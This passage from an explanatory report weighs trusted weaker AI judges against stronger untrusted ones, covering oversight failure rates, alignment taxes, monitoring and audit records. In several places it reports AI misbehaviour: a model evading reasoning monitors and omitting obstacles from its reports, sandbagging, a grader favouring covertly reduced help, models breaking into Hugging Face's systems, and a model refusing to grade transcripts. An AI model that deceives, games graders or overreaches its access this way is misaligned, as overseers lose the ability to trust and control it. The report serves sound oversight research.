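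Engels and colleagues applied the same calculation to the slopes they had measured. At a gap of 400 points in general ability, even the best number of stages gave a success rate of 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the code game and 9.4% in the simulated escape. The debate rate is only slightly better than chance, since a judge that picked a side at random would be right 50% of the time. None of these rates would be acceptable for a judge whose approval could release a dangerous model.

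The exact percentages deserve little weight. The 14 models in the study spanned only 274 points, so the results for a 400-point gap are extrapolations that also assume no rating levels off. The models date from December 2023 to early 2025, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the two highest-rated, is more than 30 points below GPT-6 Astra on Epoch's index. The overseen models misbehaved because their prompts told them to, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that failures in real oversight may depend on one another. There is also no fixed conversion between Chatbot Arena ratings and Epoch's index, so it is unknown how many months of lag 400 points represent.

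The multiplication matters more for an ordinary developer than the percentages do. Using the current trusted judge to help vet its replacement is one stage of nested oversight, and the developer repeats it with every replacement. Engels and colleagues give a formula for how long repeated oversight is likely to last. Applied to judges, it gives the time until the chance of having accepted a dishonest one reaches 50%:

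half-life = time between replacements × log(0.5) / log(1 − chance of failure per replacement)

If each replacement has a 5% chance of letting in a dishonest judge and the developer makes two a year, the chance that no dishonest judge has been let in falls to half in a little under seven years. With a 1% chance per replacement, this takes about 34 years. The developer can reduce the risk by having people or unrelated tests do much of each check, so that the verdict doesn't depend on the previous judge.

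### How a wider gap changes the choice of judge

A growing gap makes the untrusted strong judge more attractive, if its own accuracy holds up. Suppose that the weak judge's miss rate in the running example rises from 30% to 50%, while the strong judge, if honest, still misses 10%. If a deliberate pass is ten times as bad as an honest miss (*k* = 10) and a dishonest judge would pass everything, the break-even probability rises from about 2% to 4%:

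(0.50 − 0.10) / (10 − 0.10) = 4.0%

The strong judge also has to grade the improved outputs. If its miss rate rises from 10% to 30%, the break-even probability stays at about 2%, even though both judges have become much worse. The developer therefore has to measure both judges again.

The risk of deliberate misgrading may also rise. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, and it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. The two models performed similarly on most alignment evaluations. Mowshowitz thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects evaluations to become more misleading over time. His worry is reasonable, but similar scores could also mean that nothing has changed.

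If a dishonest judge's chance of recognizing the test rises from 50% to 90% with the next model, the earlier risk estimate of 1–11% rises to 1.8–18%. Its midpoint rises from 6% to about 10%, while the break-even probability rises from 2% to 4%, so the weak judge is still the better choice. With *k* at 1, the break-even probability rises from 22% to 44%, and the strong judge remains the better choice throughout.

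A trusted judge that misses half of all dangerous faults may have a lower expected loss than the alternative and still be unfit to approve a release. The developer should therefore set a maximum miss rate that applies regardless of how the judges compare, and use people or automatic tests when no judge meets it.

### What could stop the gap from growing

On some tasks, more ability stops helping a judge past a certain point. For example, a judge that runs a reliable set of tests on a program will grade it equally well whether this year's model or next year's wrote it. This corresponds to the flat top of Engels and colleagues' curve. Developers can move more work into this category by asking evaluated models for outputs that are easy to check, such as a proof that software can verify. This won't work for everything, and a program that passes its tests can still contain a fault they don't cover.

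Better tools may also narrow the gap between a weaker judge and a stronger one without closing it. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) gave judges tools for checking commentary on chess games. It reports that errors persisted even when the tools' output was correct, because the judge still had to choose the tools and interpret the results. With the same kind of help, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the stronger chess model, found errors that GPT-5.4 had accepted.

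Unlike most methods, peer prediction became more resistant to deception as the participants grew more capable than the expert. But it is vulnerable to collusion, so it is risky as the only safeguard.

Cutting the vetting lag from six months to three would halve the gap, to about 3.5 points. A developer can run automated audits and tests with planted faults within days of a model's release, but building a record of honest work takes longer. Skipping the slower checks would give the developer a more accurate judge but less reason to trust it. It would be better to start vetting earlier, for example by running each new model alongside the trusted judge from the day it becomes available, without counting its grades. By the time the developer needs a replacement, the new model will have months of real grades to check.

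### When to replace a judge

The number of outputs a judge flags is a poor guide to whether it needs replacing. In the running example, the weak judge flags 565 of 10,000 outputs. If its miss rate rose from 30% to 50%, it would still flag 545, because nearly all its flags are false alarms. A developer watching that number would probably not notice that 20 more faults were getting through.

The most direct signal is a higher miss rate on new, verified faults. Comparing 100 old faults with 100 new ones will usually reveal a rise from 30% to 50%, but detecting a rise from 30% to 40% as reliably takes about 350 of each. The developer should decide in advance what miss rate will trigger a replacement. Otherwise, they can easily accept each small deterioration because the judge was only slightly better last time.

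A cheaper signal is whether the judge can still do the tasks it grades. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) had two judges attempt each task three times and scored their attempts against checks the judges hadn't seen. This cost about 3 pence for the smaller judge and 15 pence for the frontier one. On a task about time intervals, the smaller judge succeeded all three times and the frontier judge only once. The frontier judge had also praised a bug that reflected its own misconception, while the smaller judge had resisted the same attempt to game it. Three attempts are weak evidence, but the result is a reason to test a stronger model on the task before replacing a judge with it.

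Some signals need no verified labels. One is how often the judge changes its verdict when it sees two answers in the opposite order. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* found that weaker judges did this more often. If the rate rises on a new model's outputs, those outputs may have become too hard for the judge. A rise in the share of cases that the judge refers to a stronger judge may indicate the same problem. Neither signal will reveal a judge that is confidently wrong, so they can show when to collect new labels but can't replace them.

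Developers should measure the gap again when a much stronger evaluated model is released, even if none of these signals has appeared. If a developer fitted its curve to gaps of up to 17 points, a new model 24 points ahead is outside the range it has tested.

If a judge fails the test and its misses are concentrated on tasks it can't do, reference answers or tools may be enough, without a new judge. If the misses are spread across all tasks, a more capable judge is probably the only lasting fix. Before switching, the developer should have both judges grade the same verified outputs, so that a change in the scores isn't mistaken for a change in the evaluated model.

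## The cost of trusted judges under competition

A developer that chooses a weaker, trusted judge accepts disadvantages that a less careful competitor avoids, which AI safety researchers call an alignment tax. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines this as the extra cost of ensuring that a system is aligned, compared with building an unaligned alternative, including developers' time, computing power and lost performance as well as money. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to skip the safer option.

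### Three kinds of tax

Jan Leike divided the tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022):

- A performance tax is a loss of capability compared with an unaligned model.
- A development tax is the effort and money spent on alignment, such as researchers' time and payments for human feedback.
- A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before an aligned model is ready.

Leike's main example is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. The training lowered its scores on some benchmarks, though OpenAI mostly fixed this by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training data. Leike's rough guess is that developing InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. The process took about nine months the first time and about three once the team could reuse its code and data.

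For a judge, the performance tax is the accuracy lost by using a weaker but trusted model instead of a stronger one. When the judge supplies training rewards, its lower accuracy can also slow the policy's progress or, as in several of Wang's runs, leave the policy worse than it was before training.

The development tax covers verified labels, planted faults, audits and people to check flags. Leike points out that most development costs don't depend on the size of the model. The same is probably true of testing a judge, so planting 3,000 faults is a much bigger burden for a small company than for OpenAI.

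The time-to-deployment tax is less straightforward. A developer can keep using the old judge while it vets a new one, so vetting doesn't have to delay a release, but judgments are less accurate in the meantime. Vetting causes a delay only when the old judge is no longer good enough and nothing else can replace it. Reusing the same tests makes vetting faster, but Leike warns that techniques that work on today's models will eventually fail on more capable ones.

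### When the tax is negative

Smaller models are usually cheaper and faster, which offsets some of these disadvantages. *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents*, a newsletter issue, reports that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026, it charged about twice as much for it as for its previous flagship, Claude Opus 4.8. A lower price lets the developer buy more grading, though it isn't evidence that a model is trustworthy.

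Leike suggests measuring the performance tax by how much extra computing power the aligned model needs to match the unaligned one. If the aligned model always has to write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. The same measure can be applied to judges. Suppose the weak judge in the running example costs half as much as the strong one. For the same money, the developer can have it grade every output twice and flag any output that fails either time. If the errors in the two gradings are independent, missed faults fall from 30 to 9, one fewer than the strong judge misses, so the tax on missed faults is roughly zero. But false alarms rise from 495 to 965, and the weak judge will probably repeat many of its mistakes when it grades the same output again.

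Having people check a judge's flags can easily cost more than running the judge. With one reading per output, the weak judge raises 178 more flags than the strong one. If each takes 10 minutes to check at $100 an hour, that adds about 30 hours and $3,000. If the strong judge costs 10 cents per output and the weak one 5 cents, the weak judge saves only $500. The weak judge becomes cheaper overall only if it saves more than about 30 cents per output, which is plausible for very long agent transcripts. These figures leave out the harm from the extra faults the weak judge misses.

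A weaker trusted judge can also grade better than a stronger one. GPT-5-mini did no worse than GPT-5.4 on faulty research reports, and Claude Fable 5 refused to grade METR's transcripts.

### The monitorability tax

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) measured a related tax on the models that judges watch. It examined how well a monitor can detect a model's behaviour from its chain of thought, and compared a larger model that reasoned briefly with a smaller one that reasoned for longer, at settings that made them about equally capable. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computing power overall, and this extra computing power is the monitorability tax. If the smaller model used 1.3 times as much as the larger one, for example, the tax would be 30%.

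This tax applies to the evaluated model, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy a developer loses by using a trusted judge. But Guan and colleagues also found that a weak monitor oversaw a strong agent better when it had more computing power to reason with, and that the extra computing power helped more when the monitor could read the agent's chain of thought. A developer may therefore be able to recover some of a weak judge's lost accuracy by giving it more computing power.

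OpenAI tries not to let training graders score a model's chain of thought, because a model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to hide what it is thinking. This leaves graders with less evidence, and METR's judges were worse at detecting sandbagging when they couldn't see the reasoning. The policy is also hard to follow. OpenAI disclosed that graders had accidentally scored the chain of thought in some training runs for recent models, and a Redwood Research reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis of the consequences.

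### What developers do

Developers report using both weaker models and their newest ones as judges. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) that GPT-4o could effectively monitor o3-mini, a more capable OpenAI model, by reading its chain of thought. This is a direct precedent for a weak judge overseeing a stronger model, though it concerned reward hacking in coding, which is often easy to spot in the reasoning.

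Anthropic is unusually open about using a model to help evaluate itself. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic says staff used the model extensively to debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. It acknowledges that a misaligned model could influence the systems meant to measure it, and that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

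Anthropic gives two reasons for thinking the risk was small. It believes that its standard training is unlikely to produce models with dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and it found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason is weakened by the fact that Opus 4.6 had helped to maintain and interpret some of the tests that could have revealed such goals. A separate team did critique the report on the model's capabilities, and Anthropic consulted outside experts.

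The card also reports that Opus 4.6's training included reinforcement learning from AI feedback, but its description of the training doesn't identify the model that gave the feedback. An outsider can't tell from this whether Anthropic used an older judge, the newest one available or a specialized grader.

Anthropic also used its own models as judges in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. The models rated how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the ratings drew on Slack messages and other work records, and used a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). In August, Claude reached AL4, where it does most of a task under human supervision, on 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Business Today's *Anthropic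 says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. A judge that favours its own model family could overstate Claude's contribution, and an outsider would need the underlying records to check.

The same post shows why developers rely heavily on AI judges. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An online monitor checked every action before it happened and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reviewed transcripts afterwards and flagged about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. Since the system flags one or two transcripts per thousand, people see roughly one transcript in one to two million. Even if people reviewed many more than 50 cases a week,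 they would still see almost none of the work.

Developers mostly justify these choices by citing scale, speed and their belief that the model is safe enough. Outside evaluators face the same pressures. METR, for example, relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to get through the Hugging Face transcripts.

### The competitive argument

Suppose two developers have equally capable models. One trains its next model with a trusted judge, which gives less accurate rewards, while the other uses the most capable judge available. If the more capable judge is honest, the model trained with it will probably be better. Customers switch to that model, and their money helps pay for its successor. The careful developer falls further behind and eventually has little influence over how anyone builds AI.

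Leike thinks that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch between models. He mentions OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safety measures than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was used less. He cautions that the products differed in other ways, so this is only a correlation.

The leading models are close enough for a small loss in quality to matter. In March 2026, the top models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 Elo points of one another in a ranking based on users' votes (Stanford HAI, 2026). The 22-point gap between first and fourth place means that users would prefer the leader's answer to the fourth-placed model's about 53% of the time. A developer that trained its model with a slightly worse judge could plausibly fall several places.

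The faster AI progresses, the further a judge falls behind the newest models during vetting. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's work. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's central estimate as about twice the rate of progress between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the earlier rate, a judge falls twice as far behind for each month of vetting.

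Human checks also take up a larger share of a project's time as the other work speeds up. If they take 10% of the time at first and AI makes the rest of the work ten times faster, they end up taking more than half of the new total. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a similar effect at Anthropic, where human code review has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more code. The obvious way to remove this bottleneck is to hand the checks to the strongest judge. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that a company may have the capacity for oversight and still forgo it because of the cost.

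The argument is strongest for training rewards, because the judge's errors affect the product that customers buy. It is weaker for audits and misconduct reviews, since customers never compare one company's auditor with another's. Leike makes a similar point about using AI for alignment research. If the research costs 1% of a new model's development budget before any tax, a tax of 1,000% raises it to only 11%. A developer could probably afford a very inefficient trusted judge for a few audits per release, but using one to watch 30,000 agents all day would be much more expensive.

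### Replies to the competitive argument

One reply is that careful judging is in a developer's commercial interest because bad grades harm its own products. Experiments provide good evidence that bad grades do harm, but much of that evidence favours the strong judge. In Wang's experiment, the weaker judges produced worse policies without deliberately misgrading. Evidence for the trusted judge would have to show that a capable judge's deliberate misgrades had damaged a product. The closest case is the GPT-6 Astra training grader that favoured covertly reduced help, but nobody has shown that it misgraded on purpose or that it caused Astra's behaviour.

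Another reply is that a safety incident can lose a developer the time it hoped to gain. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training after finding that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Suppose an incident would stop training for 30 days, and a trusted judge would reduce its probability from 15% to 5%. The judge would save three days on average, so on this measure alone it would be worth using if it delayed training by less than that.

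Nobody has measured that reduction, though. The break-in is evidence that better monitoring is needed in general, but not that a weaker judge would have done better than a stronger one. Some of the harm also fell on Hugging Face, and a developer that doesn't bear all the harm from its failures will spend too little on preventing them.

Shared rules could solve this problem, because a tax on every developer puts nobody at a disadvantage. The EA Forum credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with the idea of getting developers to accept the tax, by persuading them individually or helping them coordinate. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a recent proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Companies would adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of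 training. They would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

A rule like this might reward companies for having trustworthy judges, since better monitoring would let them move on to the next limit. But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, where judges supply rewards. A limit based only on loss would therefore leave companies free to compete by using riskier judges. Pachocki's proposal also allows other measurements, which would have to cover this gap.

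No shared rules for judges are in force, so we have no evidence yet that they would work. Industry leaders disagree about whether they need any. Ghaffary reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that companies would pace themselves safely, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta favoured independent evaluators and advisers. President Trump rejected new rules.

There is more evidence for using outside evaluators, who can evidently find weaknesses that a company's own process missed. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report about automated research and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section* accounted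 for changes METR expected Anthropic to make and still found gaps in the argument.

Competition limits what those reviewers can publish. In its November assessment, METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. In a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgement. Anthropic plans to give embedded evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, which would at least let them check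 one another.

Outside evaluators could plausibly reduce the alignment tax in two ways, though we know of no evidence for either. They could vet a judge once for several developers, so that each doesn't have to pay for its own tests. They could also make careful judging more commercially valuable, if customers or regulators took their findings seriously.

### A record that an outsider can check

Before using a judge, a developer should record its reasons for choosing that judge, so that nobody can later adjust them to fit the results. The following record is for a misconduct review and uses the numbers from the running example. It assumes the developer tested both judges on 400 faulty and 1,000 sound outputs.

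| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Use | Reviews transcripts of internal coding agents. A person checks every flag. Most passes get no further review. |
| Judge chosen | Trusted weak judge, with its exact version, prompt, tools and reasoning setting. |
| Best alternative | Untrusted strong judge, with the same details. |
| Miss rates | Weak 30% (95% interval 25.5–34.5%), strong 10% (7–13%). |
| False-alarm rates | Weak 5% (3.6–6.4%), strong 3% (1.9–4.1%). |
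| Source of labels and tests | Expert review and automatic tests. List any part that either judge, or a related model, wrote or debugged. |
| Risk of deliberate misgrading | 1–11% for the strong judge, assuming an even chance that a dishonest judge would recognize the 300 checks. |
| Decision rule | Minimize expected loss. With three independent chances to catch repeated misconduct, the break-even risk is 2.6%. |
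| Cost accepted | About 20 more missed faults and 178 more flags per 10,000 outputs, or 30 hours of checking. |
| Permissions | The judge can read transcripts and submit grades. It can't edit grading code, delete flags or see which outputs people will verify. |
| Later checks | People verify 500 randomly chosen passes each month. The developer replaces the judge if its miss rate on new faults exceeds 40%. |
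| Exceptions | Any use of another judge, with the reason, the date and the person who approved it. |
| Withheld information | What the public version omits, and who outside the company has seen the full version. |

The entry on labels and tests would have covered Anthropic's use of Opus 4.6 on its own evaluation infrastructure. The entry on exceptions matters most near a deadline, when a team may switch to a stronger judge for a weekend and forget to mention it.

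An outside evaluator should be able to rerun both judges on labelled outputs that the developer hasn't seen and compare the error rates with the recorded ones. They can also check the logs to confirm which judge produced the grades and whether it had only the listed permissions. They can't verify the 1–11% range this way, but they can substitute their own starting guess and see whether the decision changes. Here, someone who put the risk at 2% would choose the strong judge.

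Chan and colleagues suggest collecting some of the same information to track AI research in general. They consider lists of AI systems' permissions and records of where companies use AI in high-stakes decisions to be among the easiest measures for companies to start with. Looking back at how well oversight worked takes the most effort. They also suggest that companies share commercially sensitive figures only with selected auditors or government officials. A judge's prompts and test outputs should probably stay confidential anyway, since a future model could learn from them how to recognize the checks.
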